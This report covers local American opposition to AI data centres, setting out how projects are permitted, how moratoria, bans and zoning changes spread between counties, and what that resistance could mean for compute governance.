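# Local opposition to AI data centres: how it spreads and what it means for compute governance

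## How AI data centres get permission, and what compute governance is

Since 2025, and mostly in 2026, hundreds of American towns, cities and counties have paused, restricted or banned new data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Residents who push for these measures mostly cite noise, water, land and electricity bills. Over the same period, some researchers and governments have come to see controlling AI's hardware as the most practical way to steer or slow the technology. Both efforts affect the same buildings, though they began separately.

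Banking, shopping and email have depended on data centres for decades. AI data centres hold dense clusters of high-performance chips, and *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) explains that they use far more electricity and land than centres that mainly store files or run websites. The industry calls the largest ones "hyperscale", a term with no agreed minimum size. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a briefing for the US Congress, sets the minimum at 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, which is small by current standards. Lawmakers more often set a threshold by power draw, for example 20 or 50 megawatts.

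A megawatt is a million watts, and it measures how much electricity a site can draw at any one moment, not how much it uses over a year. Developers quote it because it gives a fair idea of how many chips a site holds and how much load it puts on the grid. Roughly half the electricity in a data centre runs the computing equipment, and cooling typically takes another 40%. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a server with eight of the leading AI chips of that time, which drew 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster of 20,000 chips, notable in early 2024, therefore needed 2,500 servers and a little over 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking. The campus being built near Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people, will draw 300 megawatts in its first phase alone, about as much as 200,000 homes on a summer day,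 according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

AI companies want many such sites because they need ever more compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI systems. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Companies made up the difference by buying more chips, because the returns were dependable. Researchers have found that a model's basic performance improves smoothly as its compute, data and size grow, a pattern they describe with scaling laws. Running finished models for millions of users takes more of the total compute than training does. One study for the Department of Energy put data centres of all kinds at 4.7% of American electricity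 use in 2024 and projected between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030.

### From land option to building permit

The developer of an American data centre needs separate approvals from different bodies. The order below is typical, though several steps overlap and the details vary by state.

Developers usually secure land first. With a land option, the developer pays an owner for the right to buy a parcel at an agreed price by a certain date. According to Quartz (2026), buyers usually work through shell companies and intermediaries, and the owner may not learn who is paying. One landowner was offered 35 times the 1988 purchase price and could learn the buyer's identity only by signing a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids signers to share what they learn. At this stage, only the owner and the company make decisions.

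Local and state officials come next, often under NDAs of their own. Virginia has the most data centres of any state, and 25 of its 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed one had such an agreement, according to *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Its publisher, the AI Now Institute, is a research group that wants tighter limits on the build-out. Wisconsin Watch (2026) found NDAs in four of Wisconsin's seven large pending projects and secrecy in the other three. The chief executive of Applied Digital, the developer at Boyce, told reporters that a possible new campus is market-sensitive information for a listed company, so an NDA keeps officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. He also conceded that the practice "feels sneaky to people". Louisiana's economic development secretary said her agency's work "just doesn't happen"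 without NDAs. That seems too strong, since officials in the state's West Feliciana Parish secured a $10 billion data centre without one and posted the contracts online.

Tax incentives are often part of these early talks. State legislatures set the general terms, and a county, city or development board then negotiates each deal. Kansas, for example, passed a 20-year sales tax exemption in 2025 for data centres costing over $250 million. The most common local incentive is an abatement, which typically freezes a property's taxable value for some years. The board or council has to vote on the deal, so the public can in principle learn about it at this stage.

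In Boyce, the state announced the deal only after the local board had approved it. Members of the state's development agency signed NDAs in December 2024, and the local board that negotiated the deal did so in January 2026. Residents had begun to hear rumours in late 2025, but officials did not answer their questions or told them the details were confidential. The board approved the deal on 23 April 2026, at a public meeting with little discussion. The state announced it in May, an angry town hall followed in June, and by late August earthmovers were clearing the site.

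The decision over which a town has most control is usually zoning, the local law that divides land into districts and lists what owners may build in each. Three situations are possible:

- Where the code already allows data centres in a district, the developer can build "by right": if the plans meet the written criteria, staff must approve them, and officials cannot attach conditions of their own.
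- Where the code allows them only with a special-use permit (also called a conditional-use permit or special exception), a zoning board, planning commission or council holds a hearing and may refuse, or approve with conditions. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permitting for Data Centers* adds that officials can later revoke such a permit if the owner breaks the conditions.
- Where the code does not allow them, the developer must ask the council to rezone the land, and the council is generally free to say no.

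Much therefore depends on what the code contained before anyone proposed a data centre. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits* describes by-right approval as current practice in many jurisdictions, though some have been moving away from it. The National League of Cities (2025) reported that Harrisonburg, Virginia, had dropped by-right approval in its industrial zones and that Loudoun County, the centre of the Virginia industry, was considering the same step. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, now lists Loudoun among the places that require special approval.

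A hearing requires public notice, which for many residents is the first firm news of a project and can come after a year or more of private work. In Hermantown, Minnesota, residents learned of a planned Microsoft data centre from records showing that city, county and utility officials had been discussing it for over a year. The Texas Tribune reports that Crusoe, the developer of a very large data centre in Abilene, told state grid officials that it typically begins local outreach after securing land. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) argues that a council that hears objections before granting permits is deciding whether to have the project at all, while one that hears them afterwards has to justify what it has already done, and the debate drifts towards the project's terms. Late notice does not always defeat opponents, though. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that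 county officials in Pennsylvania have repeatedly voted against rezoning land in Anthony Township for a data centre planned by the power company Talen.

State agencies handle most water and air permits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*, state, tribal and local agencies issue many of these permits under authority delegated by federal laws such as the Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act. A data centre needs an air permit if it burns enough fuel on site, in backup generators or its own gas turbines, and may need permits for the water it withdraws and discharges. The local utility decides whether to supply piped water. Agencies generally publish permit applications, but few residents look for them.

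The slowest step is often interconnection, the approval and equipment a large electricity user needs to join the grid. The contractors' association AGC's *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations* lists the steps as a preliminary load study, a formal application, a study of the effect on the wider system, a contract for electric service, and then construction of any new lines or substations the studies show are needed. Utility coordination and building can take from 24 to more than 60 months. The utility's engineers focus mostly on the few hours a year when demand peaks, typically the hottest afternoons and coldest nights. If the new load could cause a shortage in those hours, the data centre waits until someone builds more capacity. Utilities and regional grid operators run the process under state and federal regulators, and a town council has no vote in it unless the town owns the utility.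 Some developers try to avoid the wait with their own power plants. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry database in which a quarter of planned data centre capacity would use private generation, although only about 2% of that generation was running by mid-2026.

The construction stage involves the least deliberation. In Maryland, a rezoning takes 12 to 24 months and a preliminary plan another 12 to 18, while the grading permit takes two to three months and the building permit one or two, according to the Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026). By the time construction permits are needed, the developer may also hold vested rights, which protect a project from rules adopted after it has reached a certain stage. States differ on when that protection begins, and the date is often litigated.

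### Ways to refuse

Opponents and officials have several ways to stop a data centre, each at a different point in this sequence. The most publicised is the moratorium, a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications, usually for months or a year. Councils usually say that their zoning code does not mention data centres and that they need time to write rules. In March 2026 the council of Birmingham, Alabama, unanimously approved a 180-day pause on new applications for facilities of 20 megawatts or more. Two projects already in permitting went ahead under the old rules. Moratoria can also fail in court. DLA Piper's *Data center development* (2026), a law firm's note to developers, advises checking each one against state law and the Supreme Court's 2002 *Tahoe-Sierra* decision. The court held that not every temporary halt on building is a seizure of property that requires compensation.

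A permanent ban has no end date, though it may cover only facilities above a certain size. Officials in Groton, Connecticut, first paused data centres over 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those over 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. A zoning change is milder and more common. It may define data centres as an industrial use, confine them to certain districts, set noise limits and distances from homes, or require a special permit where building was previously allowed by right. Of 42 local measures that the Federation of American Scientists reviewed, 23 were zoning ordinances and 14 were moratoria, though the sample was not exhaustive. Like a moratorium, a zoning change mostly affects future applications.

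To stop a particular project, officials have to deny it something it needs, such as a rezoning or special permit, as in Anthony Township, or water. In April 2026 the utilities authority in Ypsilanti, Michigan, halted all new water and sewer commitments to data centres for a year. The projects affected included one that the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory were developing. In a survey of local responses, Mural (2026, *Harvard scholar*) treats the halt as an attempt to block the facilities altogether. Withholding water can also affect a project whose zoning is already secure.

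Voters can also decide directly. In June 2026, 86% of those voting in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres, the first that an American city had adopted by ballot. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a narrower measure that requires their consent for any tax incentive for a data centre developer. State law limits what can go on a ballot. Maryland's Supreme Court blocked a vote in Frederick County on a 2,614-acre data centre zone, ruling that zoning ordinances there are not open to referendum.

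Residents can challenge an approval in court over a defect in the public notice or hearing. In Ohio they have two years to bring a procedural claim, which is a long time for a lender to wait. Developers have sued over refusals in Saline Township, Michigan; Chatham County, North Carolina; and Hood County, Texas, where officials had rejected a plan because it did not make clear where the water would come from. Elections work more slowly than lawsuits. In April 2026, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed several council members who had backed a data centre. A new council cannot simply cancel rights that its predecessor granted, but it decides later applications, and councillors in neighbouring towns can see the election result.

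### Compute governance

None of the people at these hearings need have any view about AI. Compute governance starts from AI itself. The term means steering or monitoring AI development through the chips and data centres it depends on, and the idea in its present form comes from the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. (They credit Tim Hwang with an early version in 2018.)

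The paper compares compute with the other two inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone publishes or steals them, others can copy them for free and nobody can call them back. Compute is physical. It can be detected, because thousands of chips in one place need a large building and a great deal of power. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing time. Compute can also be counted, in chips and in operations per second. Its supply is concentrated, with a single company making the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, so a government needs to watch only a few firms. The paper argues that these properties would let governments see who is building powerful systems, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules against reckless projects. It lists "changing the overall pace of AI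 progress" as a possible use, though its authors disagree over which uses are desirable. It also acknowledges that finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it.

By late 2026, the main form of compute governance in use is export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and on 16 November 2026 it added rules on remote access to such chips. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) describes the new rules as an effort to stop Chinese developers from training models on the chips remotely. In November, Congress was still negotiating a bill to verify where exported chips end up, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Most schemes for building enforcement into the chips themselves remain proposals.

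Sastry and colleagues mention in passing that a big data centre has to go through a complex process of permits and power allocation, which they see as one more reason why compute is hard to hide. A county board can also refuse a data centre during this process, and by Miklian's count local governments had adopted 603 restrictions by October 2026. Refusals can matter to AI policy even if no board member was thinking about it. Many land-use decisions, made for local reasons, might add up to a de facto check on AI, a limit that no law or authority set out to impose. One refusal proves little either way, since the developer may already hold an option on land in the next county.

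## Does opposition spread, or do many places react alike?

Several hundred refusals could affect AI in a way that a single refusal cannot, but how much they matter depends partly on whether towns influence each other. If each town acts only because a developer has proposed a noisy project that needs a lot of power, restrictions will appear where projects do, and should become rarer if developers build quieter centres and pay for their own power lines. If towns also act because other towns have, restrictions can reach places that no developer has chosen yet.

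Diffusion means that one place adopts a tactic or policy because another place adopted it earlier. Acting later or being nearby is not enough to show diffusion; without the earlier adoption, the later place must have acted differently, at another time or not at all. The rival explanation is a common cause, a shared condition such as rising electricity bills that makes many places act alike without influencing each other. The sociologist Max Weber gave the example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. If the shower moved across a town, umbrellas would go up in one street after another, although nobody had copied anybody.

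Residents of a county can react to local problems and also copy their neighbours. High bills may explain why they are angry, while a neighbouring county's ordinance may explain why they ask specifically for a 180-day moratorium, and why they do so in March.

### How policies and protests travel

Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), distinguish four ways one government's choice can affect another's. A government learns when it acts on the results of a policy elsewhere. It imitates when it copies another place because of that place's standing, whether or not the policy worked there. It competes when it adjusts its rules for fear of losing out to a neighbour. It is coerced when a higher level of government pushes it towards or away from a policy. Shipan and Volden looked for all four in the antismoking rules of the 675 largest American cities between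 1975 and 2000 and found signs of each. Larger cities were better at learning, and smaller ones were more prone to imitate.

Competition between towns can encourage restrictions on data centres. A council that does not want a data centre may fear that a neighbour's refusal will send the developer its way, so each restriction gives the neighbours a reason to adopt one too. Competition can have the opposite effect on smoking bans, because a city might hold back for fear of losing diners to the next town. Coercion can also work against restrictions. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that forbids its municipalities to ban or pause data centres, according to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a legal survey of local moratoria.

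Scholars of protest have paid more attention to how news of a tactic travels. Doug McAdam and Dieter Rucht, in *The Cross-National Diffusion of Movement Ideas* (1993), traced how West German student activists of the 1960s adopted ideas from the American New Left. Personal contacts mattered most at the start, because they led the Germans to see their situation as similar to the Americans'. After that, the media could carry much of the detail. Sidney Tarrow's *The New Transnational Activism* (2005) calls spread along personal ties relational and spread through the media non-relational. He adds a mediated form, in which a go-between connects groups that did not know each other. Personal ties connect only some places, so a researcher can test for diffusion by checking whether those places act sooner. National news reaches everyone at about the same time, so diffusion through it can look exactly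 like separate reactions to a common cause.

A tactic can also spread without working. In the 1980s American students built makeshift shantytowns on campus lawns to press their universities to sell shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. Sarah Soule found in *The Student Divestment Movement in the United States and Tactical Diffusion* (1997) that the shantytowns spread among colleges of similar wealth, prestige and type, which suggests that students copied places like their own. Yet she found in *The Diffusion of an Unsuccessful Innovation* (1999) that colleges with a shantytown were no quicker to sell their shares than those without one. The popularity of data centre moratoria is therefore weak evidence that they stop data centres. A moratorium is easy to ask for and fairly easy for a council to grant, particularly if, like Birmingham's, it exempts projects already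 in permitting.

### How quickly restrictions multiplied

Miklian counts 603 restrictions on data centres that local governments in 445 counties adopted between January 2017 and October 2026. Of these, 11 date from before 2025, 58 from 2025 and 534 from the first ten months of 2026. He took the records from an updated version of Bommarito's inventory and removed those that had no usable date, did not name data centres or were still pending. Of the 603, 502 were active, 46 had been extended and six had been rescinded.

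Other counts show the same rise, though each measures something slightly different. Bommarito's first edition, in April 2026, listed 222 communities in 30 states with moratoria on data centres, energy projects or both, and about 207 of the measures covered data centres. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported that the total of bans and moratoria since 2023 had passed 300 by the end of June, mostly in the Midwest and South. In early August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. In October, ABC 10 News San Diego published *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Measures came later in California, which had four entries in the April inventory. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) counted at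 least 26 that local governments there had passed or proposed since June.

Some of the rise may come from better record-keeping. The systematic search behind Miklian's figures ran from May to July 2026, when a pause from that spring was easier to find than one that had lapsed in 2021, and the compilers marked 234 of the 603 records for further checking. Small rural townships that keep their records on paper are probably missing. The count also depends on state law. The highest courts of Pennsylvania and Virginia have held that local governments there cannot impose development moratoria, so opposition in those states has to take other forms. But the recorded increase, from 11 to 534, is so steep that an implausible number of records would have to be missing for the real increase to be gradual.

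Separate evidence that does not depend on finding ordinances supports the same conclusion. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, searched transcripts of nearly 150,000 local government meetings in 48 states. Data centres came up in less than 1% of meetings in early 2023 and in nearly 10% from March 2026. The same search for casinos, drug treatment clinics and sports arenas, which residents also tend to fight, found little change. So the rise is specific to data centres and does not reflect a general increase in disputes over land use.

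The restrictions are mostly pauses. Bommarito analysed the texts of 348 moratoria, more than four-fifths of them on data centres. The median length was a year, and 64% stated that the aim was to study the subject and write permanent standards. But more than half did not define the use they were pausing.

### What the places have in common

One condition that many places share is a gap in their zoning codes. In Bommarito's data, the reason governments most often gave for a data centre moratorium was that the existing code did not cover such buildings. American zoning laws all descend, directly or through revisions, from a model act that a federal committee drafted in the 1920s and most states adopted in some form within a decade. The local codes that followed sort land by familiar uses, and a hyperscale data centre is not quite a warehouse, an office or a light factory. Fortune (2026) described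 town boards trying in January to work out where data centres fitted, and some towns that had no zoning at all. When thousands of codes have the same gap, many town lawyers can arrive at a moratorium independently.

Data centres also bring similar complaints wherever they go. Cooling equipment and backup generators produce a steady 75 to 85 decibels outside, by Bommarito's figures, and a hyperscale centre may employ only 50 to 150 permanent workers. *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026), a study of Georgia, puts the usual number at 30 to 60. People at its workshops also complained about secrecy in choosing sites, and asked for early public meetings and standard notice periods. One Georgia project, on 513 acres in Troup County, would draw nearly 600 megawatts. In another county, Monroe, nearly 900 people came to a hearing. In Virginia, the utility Dominion Energy asked for a rate increase of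 about 15%, which it attributed partly to data centres. Similar arguments appear in Canada. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, quotes a writer in New Brunswick who asked why the province wanted a 400-megawatt data centre while it was warning residents of blackouts.

Polls suggest that these objections are common almost everywhere. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of respondents in March 2026 opposed an AI data centre in their area, 48% of them strongly, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Total opposition did not differ meaningfully between urban and rural areas, or by age, race, education or income, and majorities in both parties were opposed. In April, Gallup asked opponents to give reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources, with water and energy at 18% each, and 16% mentioned pollution, including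 noise. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Supporters mostly mentioned jobs.

The Pew Research Center's first survey on the subject, in January, found more uncertainty. In that survey, 38% thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs and 6% thought they were mostly good (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues 2026, *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas*). More people thought they were good for local jobs (25%) than bad (15%). A quarter had heard nothing about data centres. Among people who had heard a lot, 67% thought they were bad for energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Coverage may turn people against data centres, or people who already live near a disputed one may follow the news more closely. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. By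 September views had become more negative, although many people were still unsure (Kennedy 2026, *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*).

At public meetings, residents tend to speak more negatively about data centres than officials do. Rauh and colleagues split the 1,707 meetings where data centres came up into about 10,000 passages of ten sentences, and had a language model label each one by topic, speaker and tone. Where only officials spoke, the share of positive passages was nearly 25 percentage points higher than the share of negative ones. Where members of the public did most of the talking, the negative share was about 60 points higher. The model matched the researchers' own coding of tone in 76% of 128 test passages. Most disagreements involved the neutral category, which the comparison leaves out, and the model labelled only three of 50 negative passages as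 positive. A bigger reservation is that people who speak at meetings are seldom typical of their town, though polls suggest they are less unusual on this subject than one might think.

#### Is the opposition really about AI?

Some observers doubt that people are giving their real reasons. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the opposition is mostly not about physical effects. It cites evidence that support for a local data centre has fallen below support for a coal plant, which harms neighbours' health far more, and that arguments about costs and benefits move opinion by only a few percent.

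The best test of this idea so far is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% in a February and March survey to 61% in a June and July survey. The share of people who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years did not change significantly (42% in the first survey and 39% in the second). Frequent users of AI were much more hopeful about it than people who never used it, but the two groups opposed local data centres about equally, at 60% and 64%.

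A general dislike of AI therefore cannot explain why opposition grew in those months. It may still explain part of the level, since most Americans also think the government has done too little to regulate AI, and some of Gallup's opponents did name AI as their reason. Something else changed between March and July. It could have been more projects, higher bills, more news about both, or the example of other towns. (The levels in different polls are hard to compare, because Annenberg let people answer "neither" and a quarter did.)

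Discontent alone does not produce restrictions. Researchers at Caltech found similar support for a statewide ban in Texas and Michigan, but 12 counties in Michigan had bans, compared with one in Texas. Texas counties have little power over land use, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, reports that most bans come from metropolitan areas even though two-thirds of new facilities are going to rural ones, so project location alone does not explain where bans occur. A metropolitan county usually contains more towns, each with its own council and often its own planners, so it has more chances to produce a ban. Each council also has more neighbours to watch.

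### What counties do after an announcement

To measure how far restrictions follow projects, Miklian assembled dates for both in all 3,222 American counties and their equivalents. He took the projects from two public inventories (Server Country and Compute Atlas), the Environmental Protection Agency's records of air permits and facilities, and data from the research group Epoch AI. After merging duplicate entries, he had 2,191 projects, nearly all of which he could place in one of 703 counties. He then matched the projects with the 603 restrictions.

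For the timing test, he compared 274 counties whose first project had a known announcement date with 2,507 counties that had no recorded project. The method is event-history analysis, which the political scientists Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry used in 1990 to study how American states came to adopt lotteries. Each county contributes one observation a month, recording whether it adopted its first restriction that month, and leaves the data once it has. The researcher can then estimate how much more likely a county is to adopt its first restriction after a project is announced.

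First restrictions were rare, with 325 in 326,374 county-months, or about one in a thousand. After an announcement, the monthly chance of a first restriction rose by 0.89 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.25). The increase was largest early, at 1.76 points a month in the announcement month and the five months after it. It was 0.38 points in the next six months, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.49 points after that. Thirty-three counties adopted a first restriction in the first six months and nine in the next six.

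These estimates compare counties within the same calendar month. If a project was announced in May 2026, when restrictions were increasing everywhere, its county is compared with other counties in that month, so the general surge does not count as an effect of the announcement. Comparing only counties in the same state and month gave nearly the same overall result, 0.81 points.

At the average rate of 0.1% a month, a county has about a 0.6% chance of adopting a restriction within six months. Adding 1.76 points a month for an announcement raises that to about 11%, close to the raw count of 33 in 274 (12%). This comparison overstates the effect of announcements, because the average covers nine quiet years as well as 2026. Miklian's totals imply that, in 2026, counties with no recorded project adopted first restrictions at roughly 0.9% a month, or about 5% in half a year. The table shows the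 difference this makes. Its last row assumes that announcements had the same effect in 2026 as in the whole period, and the true figure could well be higher.

| County | Chance of a first restriction each month | Chance within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Typical county, average of 2017 to 2026 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| First six months after an announcement, on top of that average | 1.9% | 11% |
| No recorded project, 2026 only | about 0.9% | about 5% |
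| First six months after an announcement, 2026 only | about 2.7% | about 15% |

On the 2026 figures, an announcement roughly triples the chance of a restriction, compared with a nearly twentyfold increase on the long-run average. The simplest reading is that many counties react quickly to a project in their own area. This explanation doesn't require a neighbour's example, although a council in a hurry may still copy the wording of a neighbour's restriction.

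The timing result has several weaknesses, and the most serious concerns dates. Developers choose when to go public, and residents or officials sometimes know much earlier, as officials in Hermantown did. Nine counties adopted their first restriction before the recorded announcement, five of them within the two months before it. The dates could also overstate the link. If a project enters the public record because people are already fighting over it, the announcement and the restriction will fall close together even if the announcement caused nothing. Miklian himself treats the results as associations, since announcements and restrictions both respond to the same pressure for development.

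The six-month result also rests on only 33 first restrictions, and dropping or re-dating a handful would change it noticeably. Counting by county is imprecise too, because a restriction in one township counts for the whole county, although it binds only that township and the project may be 20 miles away. The pause in Independence, Missouri, exempted a project by the company Nebius that was already under review, yet it still counts as a restriction in the project's county.

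Miklian used language models to check 100 records in a tracker of opposition groups. The source excerpts fully supported the named group in only seven cases and partly supported it in ten. This weakens his tests of whether shared groups connect counties, but not the counts of restrictions or their timing after announcements, which come from other records.

### Restrictions where there is no project

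More than half of the adopting counties do not appear to have been reacting to a project of their own. Miklian found no recorded project in 256 of the 445 (57.5%), and in nine more the projects appeared only after the restriction. Another 147 had a project on record by the time they acted, and the order was unclear in 33. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, a newsletter on the political risks to projects, similarly reported that governments from Alaska to Florida were acting before anyone had proposed a specific data centre.

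The share is easy to misread because counties without a project are much more numerous. Among counties with a project, 27% adopted restrictions, compared with 10% of those without one, so a project makes a restriction much more likely. But 256 counties adopted restrictions without a project. Diffusion is an obvious possible explanation, since a council that has seen trouble elsewhere has a reason to write its rules in advance.

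The community development director of Northville, Michigan, explained the city's pause by pointing to events in neighbouring towns and said that Northville preferred to act early. Bommarito, who quotes the director, describes two regional waves. In Georgia, Douglas County adopted a 90-day pause in March 2025. DeKalb County followed in July with a 100-day pause that attracted more press attention, and by April 2026 at least 23 more jurisdictions in the state had adopted pauses. Many of these used the same legal form, a resolution, and lasted 90 to 180 days. In Michigan, the wave began with two townships in November 2025, and by April 2026 at least 34 communities had adopted, proposed or considered a moratorium.

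He suggests that such waves spread in four ways. Local news reports a neighbouring town's moratorium, towns share a lawyer or planning consultant, regional planning bodies bring officials together, and a developer who meets a pause in one town moves to the next, which then faces the same pressure.

The meeting transcripts give more direct evidence that communities follow what happens elsewhere. Data centres in other cities came up in between a fifth and a third of the meetings that Rauh and colleagues studied, about as often as taxes did, and speakers mentioned them more often as a warning than as a recommendation. This shows that information travels between places, but not that restrictions spread, because a resident who describes the noise in another county may not have heard that the county passed a moratorium.

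Other explanations fit the same facts. "No recorded project" means that none of the four sources lists one, but a developer using shell companies and NDAs may have been buying land in the county for a year. Officials who have signed an NDA can be responding to a project known only to people in the talks. A project just over the county line can raise bills and worries on both sides. Bills, national news and the gap in zoning codes also affected all these counties in the same year. Bommarito's account is consistent with these explanations, since he traces every regional cluster to large proposals nearby. By December 2025 Michigan had at least 16 potential sites in ten counties. Bommarito also says that his survey does not test causes.

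His chapter on battery storage shows how easy it is to mistake a common cause for diffusion. In January 2025 a fire at a large battery plant in Moss Landing, California, forced residents to leave their homes. Over the following months, cities and counties in California and towns in New York paused new battery projects. Most of these councils were probably reacting to the same fire, which they had all seen on the news, though on a map the pauses look like a policy passing from one place to the next.

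Diffusion probably played some part in the counties without projects. The officials who say they followed their neighbours have no obvious reason to make it up, and a rate of nearly 1% a month where nobody has announced anything is hard to attribute entirely to secret projects. How large a part it played is much less certain. The data so far fit either a wave driven mainly by imitation or one driven mainly by national news and electricity bills, in which neighbours supplied the wording.

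Better evidence would have to separate these possibilities county by county. The most direct would be evidence of contact between places, such as minutes in which a councillor cites another town's ordinance, an email that forwards a draft, or interviews with the people involved. Copied text would also help, especially copied mistakes. Two councils can both write "180 days" by coincidence or because state practice favours it, but they are unlikely to independently produce the same odd definition or wrong cross-reference.

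A statistical test needs places with similar projects, bills and law but different contact with an earlier adopter. If a connected county acts sooner than an unconnected one in the same state and month, and the connection existed before the dispute, a shared condition is unlikely to explain the difference. Miklian tried this for counties that share an opposition group or a news outlet. In each case the estimate pointed towards spread, but its margin of error included zero. He proposes using meeting records and starting from councils instead of disputed projects, which would include the 256 counties with no project. The records would also show whether a council had heard of another town's moratorium before it wrote its own.

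## Organisations that connect separate local campaigns

Residents fighting a data centre in Michigan seldom know anyone who has fought one in Georgia, but a national environmental group may know people in both places. Scholars of social movements call it brokerage when a person or organisation links groups that had no contact before and then mediates between them. Tarrow's mediated form of diffusion depends on brokerage. If brokers help moratoria spread from county to county, a few well-connected organisations could have a large effect on where restrictions appear.

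Brokerage is easy to confuse with other signs of a growing movement. A national group that signs up another thousand members in Michigan is brokering only if it puts them in touch with people elsewhere. Brokers often build coalitions, or agreements to act together, but groups that have worked together for years can form one without a broker, and hundreds of groups can sign the same letter without ever speaking to each other. Neighbouring towns may not need a broker either, since their residents already share shops, schools and local papers. The clearest evidence of brokerage would be an exchange between distant places that both sides trace to the same organisation.

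### Evidence from sit-ins and fracking

In the spring of 1960, Black students across the American South occupied lunch counters that refused to serve them. Sociologists have argued ever since about whether civil rights organisations directed the sit-ins or students copied each other. *The Dynamics of Protest Diffusion* (Andrews and Biggs, 2006) covers 334 southern cities day by day for the ten weeks after the first sit-in, in Greensboro, North Carolina. Sit-ins began in 66 of them. Earlier research had concentrated on cities that had sit-ins, so it could not show how they differed from cities that did not.

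Having a few committed activists already in town made a first sit-in more likely. The size of the NAACP made no detectable difference, although it was by far the largest civil rights organisation and about 1.5% of the South's urban Black population belonged to its branches. In a typical city, a chapter of the much smaller Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) raised the chance of a first sit-in on any given day from 0.22% to 0.64%. CORE had chapters in only 12 of the cities, and the one in Tallahassee, Florida, had 18 paying members.

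Organisers from outside mostly arrived later. One CORE official did telephone members in Tallahassee and urge them to start on 13 February, and they did. But Andrews and Biggs found few cases like it. Usually a city's students acted first and then asked the national organisations for money, training and legal help. Personal ties between cities seem to have mattered even less. A sit-in at one college did not noticeably raise the chance of one at the colleges it played at sport, and the researchers found no protester who had first heard of the sit-ins from a friend in another city. Most had heard about them in the news. (Sporting links are a crude stand-in for friendship, so the statistical result alone would be weak.)

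Data centre opponents may need outside help earlier than the students did. A handful of people could start a sit-in on their own, but a moratorium needs a council majority and wording that can survive a lawsuit. New York's fight over fracking, the technique of releasing gas from shale by pumping in liquid under pressure, is a closer precedent. Two lawyers, Helen and David Slottje, travelled from town to town advising officials on how to use land-use law to keep drilling out. Between 2008 and 2012, local governments in the state passed about 287 measures against fracking and 47 in favour.

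In *Social Networks and Policy Entrepreneurship*, Arnold, Nguyen Long and Gottlieb (2016) studied which advocates succeeded in local fracking debates. They asked town clerks to name the people who had pushed hardest on each side, then used 931 local news articles to map who had taken part in the same hearings, meetings and rallies. This produced usable maps for 56 municipalities. Opponents of fracking who won a local measure had about 22 more connections than the average person in their town's network, while those who failed had only about two more. The successful opponents were also more often linked to people with few other contacts, which suggests that they brought newcomers into the debate. An opponent had a 79% chance of getting a measure passed where the network was loosest and a 24% chance where it was most tightly knit. Successful supporters of fracking relied on direct access to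 well-connected local insiders.

The comparison of connections covers only 27 opponents and 15 supporters, and the result for loose networks narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The links are also between people in one town's debate rather than between towns. Because the data cover a single period, Arnold and colleagues cannot tell whether advocates opened up the debate or chose towns where it was already open.

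### What brokers carry between data centre fights

National groups have most visibly given local campaigns a common demand. On 8 December 2025 Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that had also campaigned against fracking, and more than 230 state and local groups asked Congress for a national halt to new data centres. According to Truthout's *As Towns and Cities Fight Off Data Centers, Calls Grow* (2025), the letter dealt mostly with electricity prices, water and pollution, but also raised AI's effects on jobs and economic concentration. Six months later, organisers launched a Stop Data Centers Coalition and said that over 500 organisations from 47 states had joined. These numbers show wide agreement but are weak evidence of brokerage between local campaigns, because a group can sign a letter and never hear from the other signatories.

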